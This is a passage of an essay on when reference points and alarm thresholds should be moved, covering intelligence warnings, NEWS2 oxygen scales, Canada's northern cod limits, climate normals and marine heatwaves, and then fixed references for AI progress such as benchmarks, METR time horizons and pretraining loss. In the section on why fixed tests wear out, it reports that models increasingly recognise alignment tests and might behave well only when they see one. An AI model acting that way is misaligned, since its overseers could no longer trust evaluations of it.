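These cases can't show how often indicator lists work, because people study 1973 and 2022 knowing that wars followed. To measure false alarms, researchers would also need records of every build-up that ended without an attack, including the judgements analysts made at the time. After failing to predict the invasion of Czechoslovakia, for example, many US officials needed less evidence to become alarmed. They feared that Romania would be next, even though Grabo saw almost no sign of Soviet troops gathering on its border.

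A long record of correct forecasts is also weak evidence that a method can warn of attack. Someone who predicts "no attack" every week will be right in 51 weeks of a year with one attack, but will give no warning of it. Zlotnick pointed out that live trials would have to run through many quiet periods to produce even a few surprises, which would be too few to compare two methods.

Nobody has randomly given indicator lists to some intelligence agencies but not others, so there is no control group. Hindsight also makes it easier to recognise which reports mattered. Before the attack, these reports were mixed with rumours, some of them false.

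A warning that prevents the event will look like a false alarm, as it does on a hospital ward. In the 1969 trial, low probabilities scored better because no attack came. But if Soviet leaders had considered attacking and changed their minds, an estimate of 40 per cent in August might have been reasonable. An alert can also cause an attack by frightening the other side into striking first.

### Acting on less than certainty

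Grabo argued that leaders who wait for proof will usually wait too long, because an adversary can hide its decision until the last moment or change its mind. In 1962, Roberta Wohlstetter had already drawn much the same lesson from Pearl Harbor, writing that plans must work without certainty.

The amount of evidence a government needs before responding depends on what the response costs. Suppose an alert costs 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of damage if an attack came. The alert is worth ordering if the probability of attack is above 5 per cent. In the earlier example, the first report raises the probability to 9 per cent, so that report would be enough. A full mobilisation that costs 10 units and prevents the same damage is worth ordering only above 50 per cent, so the government would need all five reports before ordering it.

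This calculation leaves out the effect of repeated alarms. Hitler postponed his attack on Western Europe several times in 1939 and 1940. Many of the warnings had been correct when given, but each postponement made the next warning less credible. Neither France nor the Netherlands had its forces on alert when the attack came on 10 May 1940.

Quiet precautions partly avoid that drawback. Grabo thought the US Navy could have saved its fleet by routinely dispersing ships from Pearl Harbor, even if every judgement about Japan's intentions had been wrong.

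Some responses to a warning need proof. In September 1962, US intelligence agencies judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would put strategic missiles in Cuba. Grabo points out that even a correct estimate would not have let President Kennedy confront the Soviet Union, because he needed evidence that would convince the American public and other governments. Suspicion alone could still have justified more reconnaissance flights.

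## When should a reference point be moved, and by whom?

A reference point should move when people learn something new about the reference itself, such as how small a fish stock can safely become, not merely because a reading is unwelcome. Someone who doesn't gain from the change should make the decision, give the reasons before knowing the result, and keep the old series alongside the new one.

Few revisions pass all four tests, and those that fail can allow recalibration to return, as it did when NASA redefined failure for its turbine blades. But refusing every revision is also a mistake, because some reference points were wrong from the start and others become outdated. An alarm tied to one of these may never switch off, which makes it as useless as an alarm that never fires.

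### Patients who are never in the normal range

Some people with long-term lung disease have an oxygen saturation of about 90 per cent even when they are well. On NEWS2's ordinary scale they get 3 points for this at every check, which leaves them 2 points short of an urgent review.

Staff might also respond by giving oxygen, which can be dangerous for patients with type 2 respiratory failure. Their lungs can't clear enough carbon dioxide, and extra oxygen can make the build-up worse. Guidelines therefore recommend an oxygen saturation of 88 to 92 per cent for these patients. According to *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score*, critics of the original score feared that it would encourage staff to give them too much oxygen.

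The Royal College of Physicians added a second oxygen scale in December 2017. These are the points for saturation alone:

| Saturation | Ordinary scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, breathing air | 3 | 0 |
| 86%, breathing air | 3 | 1 |
| 97%, on extra oxygen | 0 | 3 |

The second scale is more lenient about low readings but stricter about high ones in patients on oxygen. A revision should look like this if its purpose is to fit the patient and not just to reduce the number of alarms.

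Staff may use the second scale for the wrong people. Someone with healthy lungs who develops pneumonia and whose oxygen saturation drops to 90 per cent should get 3 points, but would get none on that scale.

Researchers disagree about which patients should be scored on the second SpO2 scale. *National early warning score (NEWS) and the new alternative SpO2 scale* describes three studies. The group behind the original score found no support for a second scale, but had to identify patients with type 2 respiratory failure from diagnosis codes, which are not fully reliable. Echevarria and colleagues studied 2,600 emergency patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and got the best predictions by using the second scale for all of them, not only those with proven type 2 failure. Hodgson and colleagues found that the original score already worked fairly well in 942 similar patients. All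 three studies tested how well the scales predict bad outcomes, but not whether the second scale stops staff from giving too much oxygen, which was the main reason for adding it.

Australian hospitals also let doctors alter a single patient's calling criteria, the limits at which nurses must call for help. In New South Wales, nurses must call for a doctor's review at some limits and for a medical emergency team at more extreme ones. The standard limits there have hardly changed in more than ten years, according to *In-hospital outcomes among older medical inpatients admitted to aged care wards*. A standard can therefore stay fixed while doctors make exceptions for individual patients.

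Suppose nurses must call the team when systolic blood pressure falls below 90, and a patient's pressure is 88. If old records show that it has been 88 for years, lowering the limit to 80 prevents a pointless call every few hours. If it was 120 last week, the same change would prevent a call the patient needs. The doctor who lowers the limit also benefits, because fewer calls mean fewer interruptions. The change is easier to justify if it relies on readings from before the illness, expires after a set time and leaves the standard limit visible on the chart.

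### Canada's northern cod

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Boats caught 810,000 tonnes in 1968, but the stock collapsed in the early 1990s. In 1992 Canada declared a moratorium on fishing, which put about 30,000 people out of work. Small inshore fisheries continued in most years.

Canada sorts fish stocks into critical, cautious and healthy zones. The limit reference point, which divides the critical zone from the cautious one, is supposed to mark the size below which a stock suffers serious harm. From 2010, the limit for northern cod was the average spawning stock (the weight of fish old enough to breed) in the 1980s, the last time a moderate number of young fish had joined the population.

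Scientists revised both the model and the limit at a meeting in October 2023, as Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) explains. They extended the model, which had covered only the years since 1983, back to 1954 using catch and tagging records. They also added surveys of young cod and data on capelin, a small fish that cod eat. This let them estimate how the number of young fish depends on the number of parents, and from that the spawning stock that would support the largest sustainable catch. They set the new limit at 40 per cent of that stock, in line with national guidelines.

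The old model put the 2021 stock at 411,000 tonnes, or 0.52 times the old limit. The new model put it slightly lower, at 368,000 tonnes, but this was 1.16 times the new limit. The department stated that the change in status came from a lower limit, not from more cod. The ratios imply that the limit fell from about 790,000 tonnes to about 317,000. (The department's next assessment puts the old limit only about 40 per cent above the new one, which doesn't fit these figures.)

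A longer record often makes the current stock look worse, as it did for hawksbill turtles. Here it made the stock look better, because the scientists used the extra years to estimate what the stock could produce instead of averaging over better times.

The moratorium ended eight months later, on 26 June 2024, when the fisheries minister, Diane Lebouthillier, reopened the commercial fishery with a quota of 18,000 tonnes (Government of Canada, 2024). The main inshore fishery had been allowed about 13,000 tonnes a year during the moratorium. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) had estimated a 22 per cent chance that the stock was still in the critical zone, and a 42 per cent chance that it would be there in 2027 even with no fishing. A briefing note from May 2024 shows that the department recommended keeping the moratorium,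 while political advisers argued that reopening the fishery would be "politically a victory" (National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery*).

The quota rose to 38,000 tonnes in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026. *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (Government of Canada, 2026) explains the second increase by noting that the stock was in the healthy zone for the first time since 1992. But in March 2024 the department had not yet defined where that zone began. It set the boundary in September 2025, at twice the limit.

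### A rule that stayed fixed while the number moved

The 40 per cent rule has not changed since 2023, but the department recalculates the limit at each assessment. Each limit in this table is the estimate of the stock divided by the published ratio of stock to limit.

| Assessment | Spawning stock (tonnes) | Ratio to current limit | Implied limit (tonnes) | Ratio to old limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
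| Old model, for 2021 | 411,000 | 0.52 | 790,000 | 0.52 |
| New model, for 2021 | 368,000 | 1.16 | 317,000 | 0.47 |
| 2024 | 342,000 | 1.24 | 276,000 | 0.43 |
| 2025 | 524,000 | 2.0 | 262,000 | 0.66 |
| 2026 | 542,000 | 2.28 | 238,000 | 0.69 |

Between the first row and the last, the estimated stock grew by about a third, while its ratio to the official limit more than quadrupled. The limit has fallen by a quarter since the 2023 revision alone. If it had stayed at 317,000 tonnes, the healthy zone would begin at 634,000, and the 2026 stock would still be in the cautious zone.

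The limit falls because it depends on the stock's estimated productivity. It is set at 40 per cent of the stock size that would give the largest sustainable catch, and that size shrinks if more cod die of natural causes. The stock can therefore get a better rating when conditions worsen, even if it hasn't gained any fish. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the stock's perceived status has tended to improve more than the amount of cod justifies.

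Some of the deaths the model treats as natural may be unreported catches. Independent analysts have suggested this for the years around the collapse, and the department could not rule it out. If they are right, past overfishing has helped lower the limit meant to prevent overfishing.

### The arguments over the cod

Supporters of the lower limit argue that the old one had become unattainable. Jake Rice, a former chief scientist at the department, said in Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Northern cod quota controversy* that climate change had strengthened the cold Labrador Current and reduced the stock's productivity. He thought no form of management could make the stock much larger under present conditions. Paul Regular, who leads the assessment, also thought the old limit didn't suit the new conditions. Carey Bonnell, an executive at a fishing company, called for a "new normal standard".

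The official method differs slightly from this argument. The scientists averaged death rates over all years since 1954, because national policy favours the longest available record. If the ocean has changed permanently, recent years would be a better guide and might give an even lower limit.

Critics reply that Canada has changed the label instead of rebuilding the stock. The environmental group Oceans North had reacted mildly to the new limit, declaring its support for evidence-based management in *New Science for Depleted Northern Cod Stock Highlights Importance of Evidence-based Management* (2023). It objected much more strongly to the boundary of the healthy zone. Scientists set the lower limit, but fishery managers set this boundary and can consider the industry's needs. Oceans North's *New DFO definitions don’t mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025) points out that a stock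 could now count as healthy at 270,000 tonnes below the old critical limit. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* makes a similar objection to the 2026 assessment.

Events since then have helped the supporters somewhat. On the latest estimates, the spawning stock grew from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026, so the critics can no longer say it has stalled. Fishing has also killed only a small share of the cod each year since 2004. But the estimate for 2025 fell from 524,000 to 449,000 tonnes within a year, after the minister had doubled the quota.

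The 2023 revision seems defensible because the scientists had learned something about how the stock reproduces. The repeated lowering of the limit since then is harder to defend as a safeguard, even if each calculation is correct.

### Moving a limit as the ocean changes

A fish stock's natural size can change with the climate, so fisheries scientists sometimes recalculate how large the stock would be now if nobody had ever fished it. They call this figure dynamic B0. If the real stock and dynamic B0 have both fallen by half, changes in the ocean probably caused the decline, but if only the real stock has fallen, the cause is probably fishing.

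Keeping an old reference point can do harm. In the earlier example, fishing stopped when the stock fell to 20,000 tonnes. If a warmer sea could support only 18,000 tonnes even without fishing, the fishery would stay closed for ever, and the closure could never achieve its aim.

The opposite mistake can destroy a stock. A shortage of young fish may mean that the ocean has become less productive, or that fishing has left too few adults to breed. Both causes produce the same decline for years. If managers attribute the shortage to the ocean and lower the limit when the cause is fishing, they allow more fishing of a stock that already has too few breeding adults.

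A less productive stock also can't withstand the same rate of fishing. If fish grow more slowly or produce fewer surviving young, catching 20 per cent of them a year may be too much wherever the limit is set. A consistent revision would therefore reconsider the share that may be caught as well as the limit. As of its 2026 assessment of northern cod, the department had defined both zone boundaries but not a maximum rate of removal. The government puts the total harvest rate under the 2026 quota at 12 per cent.

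### Two kinds of climate normal

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) faced the same problem and kept two reference points: a climate normal that it now updates every decade, and the fixed period 1961–1990. People use normals both to judge current conditions and to estimate what weather to expect.

The old rule served the second purpose badly. Normals covered separate 30-year blocks, so the official normal in 2015 was still 1961–1990 and would have stayed so until the end of 2020. By 2015, the midpoint of 1961–1990 was already about 40 years in the past.

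If a region warms by 0.2°C per decade, its 1991–2020 normal will be 0.6°C warmer than its 1961–1990 normal. A year that is 1.0°C above the older normal will be only 0.4°C above the newer one, so anyone who saw only the newer figure would miss more than half of the warming.

In 2014, WMO proposed keeping 1961–1990 as the fixed reference period for studying climate change until there was "a compelling scientific case" for replacing it, according to PreventionWeb's *Scientists urge more frequent updates*. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to move the fixed reference, while the working reference moves on a published schedule, regardless of how hot recent years were.

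### What counts as a marine heatwave?

Ocean scientists have not settled on a similar arrangement. They commonly define a marine heatwave as a period of at least five days when the sea is warmer than the 90th percentile for that place and time of year. The percentile usually comes from a fixed period, such as 1982–2011. *Baseline matters* (Smith, Sen Gupta and colleagues, 2025) looked at 100 studies of marine heatwaves and found that 96 used only a fixed baseline.

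As the sea warms, a fixed threshold eventually stops separating unusual days from ordinary ones. If temperatures follow a normal distribution, about 10 per cent of days exceed the threshold at first. This rises to 39 per cent after warming of one standard deviation, 76 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three. The Gulf of Maine was in a marine heatwave for more than 80 per cent of 2021, according to an official report that used a fixed baseline.

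Amaya, Jacox and colleagues (2023), in *Marine heatwaves need clear definitions so coastal communities can adapt*, argued for reserving the term "marine heatwave" for temperatures that are extreme compared with a moving baseline. They proposed "total heat exposure" for the combined effect of heatwaves and long-term warming. Their main reason was that heatwaves and long-term warming call for different responses. A fishing fleet might stay in port during a short heatwave, but may need new grounds, permits and gear if the sea is warming permanently. They also worried that people would stop paying attention if scientists described the sea as extremely warm all the time.

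A published reply, *Marine heatwaves definition duel heats up*, objected that a moving baseline can't reveal the growing risk from climate change and could suggest that extremes and their effects will hardly change. If the baseline keeps up with the warming, about 10 per cent of days will always exceed the threshold unless the pattern of variation changes. The fear of desensitising the public can support either a fixed or a moving baseline, because a moving baseline adjusts to the warming just as people's sense of what is normal does.

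The biological evidence favours a fixed baseline for many purposes. Smith and colleagues report that marine heatwaves are harming habitat-forming species in more places. This matches the rise in heatwaves measured against a fixed baseline, but not the pattern measured against a baseline with the warming removed. Slow-breeding species can't adapt quickly, so the old temperature limits still matter to them. A moving baseline may suit species that go through many generations in 30 years, or a new fishery based on fish that have moved in from warmer water.

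A moving baseline also suits research on causes and forecasting. It removes the long-term trend, which makes the effects of El Niño and other short-term influences easier to see. A fixed baseline can make forecasts look better than they are, because predicting a heatwave is easy when the sea temperature is nearly always above the threshold.

Amaya, who led the call for a moving baseline, co-wrote *Baseline matters*, which does not settle who should define the term "marine heatwave". The paper suggests that decision-makers may need figures from several baselines. Another option is to keep the reference point and add higher categories, as NOAA did with its coral alerts.

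The US team behind the New England report planned that from 2023 it would use a moving baseline for marine heatwaves and keep reporting temperatures against the fixed one under another name.

### Which revisions pass the tests?

| Revision | New knowledge about the reference? | Reasons before the result? | Old series kept? | Decided by someone with nothing to gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second oxygen scale | Yes | Yes, before each patient's reading | The raw readings | Largely |
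| Altered criteria for one patient | Only with older records | Rarely | Only if the chart shows both limits | No, if the doctor also answers the calls |
| Cod limit, 2023 | Yes | Unclear | In the 2023 comparison | Largely |
| Cod limit, recalculated since | Partly | The rule, but not the number | Not in the official status | Largely |
| WMO's normals | Yes, the climate had changed | Yes, on a schedule | Yes | Yes |
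| New England heatwaves | No, a change of purpose | No | Yes | Yes |

The cod scientists chose the 40 per cent rule at the same meeting where they calculated the stock's new status, so they may have known what status the rule would give. They had also considered three alternatives, including the averages for the 1970s and 1980s. Choosing a rule before anyone ran the new model would have answered the suspicion that they picked it for its result.

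Competent judges with nothing to gain are often hard to find. The people who know most about a fishery usually work in it or for the department that manages it, and AI companies face a similar problem when they revise their own safety thresholds. It is also not always obvious who gains. FFAW-Unifor, the union that represents Newfoundland's fish harvesters, had pressed for a new cod limit for years and welcomed it in 2023 (NTV's *FFAW applauds new Northern Cod assessment model from DFO* (2023)). The following July it went to court over the minister's decision to end the moratorium. The union complained that she had rejected a recommendation for a more limited fishery (*Federal Fisheries Minister Chose to Re-Open Northern Cod Commercial Fishery* (2024)). In this case, the most important separation was between the scientists who revised the limit and the minister who decided what to do about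 it.

Keeping the old series is the easiest test to pass, and it limits the damage when a revision fails the others. The New England team changed its definition after an awkward result, but anyone who distrusts the change can still look up the fixed-baseline figures. Critics of the cod decision could do something similar because the department had published the stock's ratio to the old limit. *Moving the Benchmark Won't Rebuild Northern Cod*, a critics' fact sheet, compares the current stock of about 540,000 tonnes with the old limit of about 790,000. The cod would still be in the critical zone under that limit.

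## What could serve as a fixed reference for AI progress?

No existing measure of AI progress is stable, cheap and closely tied to harm. Tests with fixed questions stop being useful within a year or two. Longer-lasting measures either depend on knowing how people work without AI, which is getting hard to observe, or leave out much of what makes a model capable. Keeping old models so that researchers can retest them would make most of the other measures more trustworthy.

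### Do people get used to AI?

There is some evidence that AI shifts the standards people judge by. In 2023 the psychologists Santoro and Monin published five studies with 5,111 participants. According to Stanford's business school, about 800 people in the main experiment read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential 20 attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that machines seem to lack, such as personality and morality.

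If people redefine what is human as machines improve, "as capable as a person" is partly a moving baseline. Newer work suggests that the standard can also move the other way. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that participants who met AI agents with social and emotional abilities saw a humanlike mind in them, and then judged real people to be less human. The effect reversed when the agents had abilities unlike those of humans.

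These experiments measured people's ideas about humans, not their alarm about machines, and reading a single article is a poor substitute for living with AI for years. Santoro and Monin ask whether people will get used to AI advances, but leave the question open. The case for a fixed reference therefore still rests mostly on evidence from fish stocks, coloured dots and turbine blades.

### Why a fixed test wears out

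Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Long Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best score rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 41.3 per cent in November 2026.

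The exam's low starting score was partly by design, because its makers filtered out questions that the best models of the time could answer. Any improvement in the models then shows up quickly. A simple model of test scores explains why the same test later stops showing improvement:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and one more unit of ability raises the score to 73 per cent. But if the model is four units above the test's difficulty, one more unit raises the score only from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent. Because of this saturation, a trend alarm based on the score would show progress slowing sharply even if ability were growing as fast as ever.

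Errors in the answer key lower the ceiling further. If 5 per cent of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model would score about 95 per cent, and a model that scored 99 per cent would probably have seen the key.

Models can see a fixed test in advance, because developers train them on text from the internet, where questions and answers tend to end up. A model that can search the web during the test may also find them. Test makers can keep their questions secret, but then they have to be careful about where they run the models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, keeps some of its tasks private and tests open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) only through providers that agree not to retain the data.

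Test makers can also replace bad questions. Humanity's Last Exam now has a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 68 per cent in October 2026. The refined version is probably a better test, but the 68 per cent is not directly comparable with the original 8 per cent. The revision is a rebaselining, so some models need to take both versions.

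High scores on hard questions can also hide failures on easy ones. In November 2026 Google researchers published Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86 per cent. Most errors came from problems with visual perception. The researchers had chosen questions that some model had already got wrong, so the failures are not typical of everyday use. But for anyone relying on an AI system for thousands of small decisions, the 86 per cent matters more than a record score on an exam for specialists.

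Passing a test may also overstate a model's ability or safety. METR's *Notes* report that software project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed a standard test's automatic checks. Another note reports that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their alignment from tests of their ability, often because the setting looks fake. Such a model might behave well only when it recognises an alignment test, in which case its score would be a poor guide to harm.

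### Task length in human hours

METR's time horizon tries to avoid the ceiling by measuring how long a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

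log odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80 per cent chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour one. The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

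GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's first paper had found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recently, they have doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Measuring AI progress by task length in hours has the advantage that there is no longest possible task, but in practice evaluators run out of long tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The following month it reported that even the larger set was nearly saturated, and its 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty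 and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks, along with an index of general ability, but they titled their paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

Changing the tasks used to measure AI progress can change the results even when the models stay the same. METR found that its January revision altered the horizons of existing models mainly because the task set was different, and partly because of random noise. It has kept the old series available alongside the new one and publishes a log of revisions, which includes the correction of a statistical mistake in March 2026. This is good practice by the standards of the fisheries and climate examples.

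The time horizon is also a less even unit than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend alarm set on the doubling time could have fired as models moved through this easier range, even if their underlying ability was growing steadily.

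The tasks are also tidier than most work, since they come with full instructions and a computer can check the result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmarks with internal data from two companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would matter little to an alarm, which needs to detect change, but Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, the benchmark exaggerates the speed of change as well as the level.

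### Losing the people who work without AI

Measuring AI progress in human hours requires people who are willing to work without AI. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. When METR tried to repeat the study with newer tools, many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, so it had to redesign the experiment.

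The people and tasks that remain in such a study are likely to be those that AI helps least. Suppose every task takes four hours by hand. With AI, half the tasks take one hour and the other half take three and a half. The true average saving is 44 per cent. If developers submit only the second kind of task because they don't want to risk doing the first kind by hand, the study will find a saving of 12.5 per cent, and this gap will widen as AI becomes more useful.

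METR has used 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with a coding agent to try to estimate how much time AI saves. This doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but somebody still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. People who haven't worked without AI for a year or two may no longer know.

The time horizon could have the same problem. If a task takes an expert ten hours alone and two hours with AI, and METR can find only experts who use AI, a model that can barely complete the task would appear to have a two-hour horizon instead of a ten-hour one. The timings METR has already collected are like the early years of a fish survey, because it may be impossible to collect them again. For the longest tasks, METR already relies partly on experts' estimates.

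### One scale from many tests

No single test lasts, so the research group Epoch AI combines many. Its Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same kind of formula as the one for saturation, with an added steepness parameter for each test, and estimates every model's ability and every test's difficulty at once.

Suppose model A scores 50 per cent on an old test and 12 per cent on a new one. By the simple formula, the new test is two units harder. A later model B that scores 50 per cent on the new test is two units better than A, even if B never took the old test. Model C, which scores 88 per cent on the new test, is four units better than A. C would have scored 98 per cent on the old test, which is too close to the ceiling to measure its ability well.

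Epoch AI's scale needs fixed points, as a thermometer does. One is GPT-5, which Epoch sets at exactly 150. GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scored 158.55. Small differences between models' scores are hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.07, with an interval from 153.04 to 157.24, and its successor, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 156.22, well inside that interval. The 8.55-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro is much clearer.

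A chain of tests also accumulates errors. If each link has an independent error with a standard deviation of one unit, the total error across four links has a standard deviation of two units. New tests and results can change the estimates for old models too, so anyone who uses the index as a reference should archive each edition.

The choice of tests also matters. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures of ability around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but not on a fourth. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The fourth measure is based on WeirdML V2, a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not concentrated their training on that kind of task, so the speedup on the other three measures may partly reflect what they chose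 to train for.

An index can show that the pace of progress has changed without showing why. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that AI's help with research probably explained much of this, but had no decisive evidence. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the reason. Perhaps Anthropic just benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so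 outsiders can't easily settle the matter.

### Prediction loss

Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Their loss is a measure of how badly they predict text they haven't seen:

loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. The text can stay the same indefinitely, and no human has to do anything for comparison. Loss can approach a floor, because some text is unpredictable, but it has kept falling long after many tests saturated.

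In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued for loss, also called log-perplexity, as a shared measure and published OpenAI's own record. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 per cent. Those increases look small compared with the models' new abilities, which is one reason loss is hard to interpret.

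In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's record, all measured on the same private sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's showed this break at the time, although it looks like exactly what a trend alarm should catch. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to think, and that this ability can raise test scores while loss hardly changes.

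There is good evidence for at least the second half of that idea. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. An alarm based on loss alone would have given almost no signal when reasoning models arrived.

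Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published the company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki's. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much leaving out reinforcement learning matters. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch's index still rose 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight scores did (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). So loss would miss about half of the progress in those models. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading closed models.

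The break in OpenAI's record may also reflect changes at OpenAI more than progress in AI generally. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Anthropic's curve gives this some support. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, partly because the loss had already been falling steadily. The two companies use different texts, so nobody can compare their loss levels.

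Even a fixed text needs a fixed way of scoring. If a model's total loss on a text of 1,000 tokens is 900, its loss is 0.90 per token. If the next model divides the same text into 900 longer tokens and has the same total loss, its loss is 1.00 per token, so it appears to have got worse. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove the problem. OpenAI changed the way it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of text is small.

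### Keeping old models

Ivanov could do his analysis because anyone can download open-weight models and run them again. He measured their loss on code, web pages and other text, and got similar results with each. Outsiders can't run a closed model again once the company stops offering it.

If researchers keep an old model, they can give it tests that nobody had thought of when it was released, just as the salmon samples let geneticists investigate a new question years later. Old scores show only how the model did on earlier tests.

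Keeping old models also helps when a test changes. Suppose an old model scored 50 per cent on the first version of a test and a new model scores 60 per cent on the second, an apparent gain of 10 points. If the old model scores only 35 per cent on the second version, that version is harder, and the real gain on it is 25 points. Canada's fisheries scientists had to make similar corrections when their survey changed ships and gear.

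Fresh questions can expose leaked answers in the same way. If a new model beats an old one by 30 points on published questions but by only 10 on equally hard questions written last week, some of its lead probably comes from exposure to the published answers.

The details of the test still have to stay fixed, because an old model may do much better with today's tools and instructions than it did at release. Researchers should run the old model with both its original setup and a current one, since the difference in scores shows how much progress came from the tools and instructions.

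Storing a model costs little compared with training it, but running it may require old software and hardware that somebody has to maintain. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This keeps the models from being lost but doesn't give outsiders access to them.

### Forecasts with a date on them

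A written forecast records what people expected, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they had predicted everything. It works best when it forecasts a measure that somebody else will publish.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back at arguments for expecting very fast AI progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that. He estimated that horizons had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, so progress had sped up, but much less than it might have. The eight-hour figure made it easier for him to tell a fast year from an extraordinary one.

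Without an agreed measure, people can compare AI progress with the same forecast and reach opposite conclusions. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI rapidly taking over AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compared the scenario with METR's finding that research at Anthropic was going about twice as fast, and concluded that events were several months ahead of it. Naam compared the scenario's task horizons with OpenAI's and Google's own data and found them more than 100 times too long. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz checked the speed of research and Naam checked the length of tasks.

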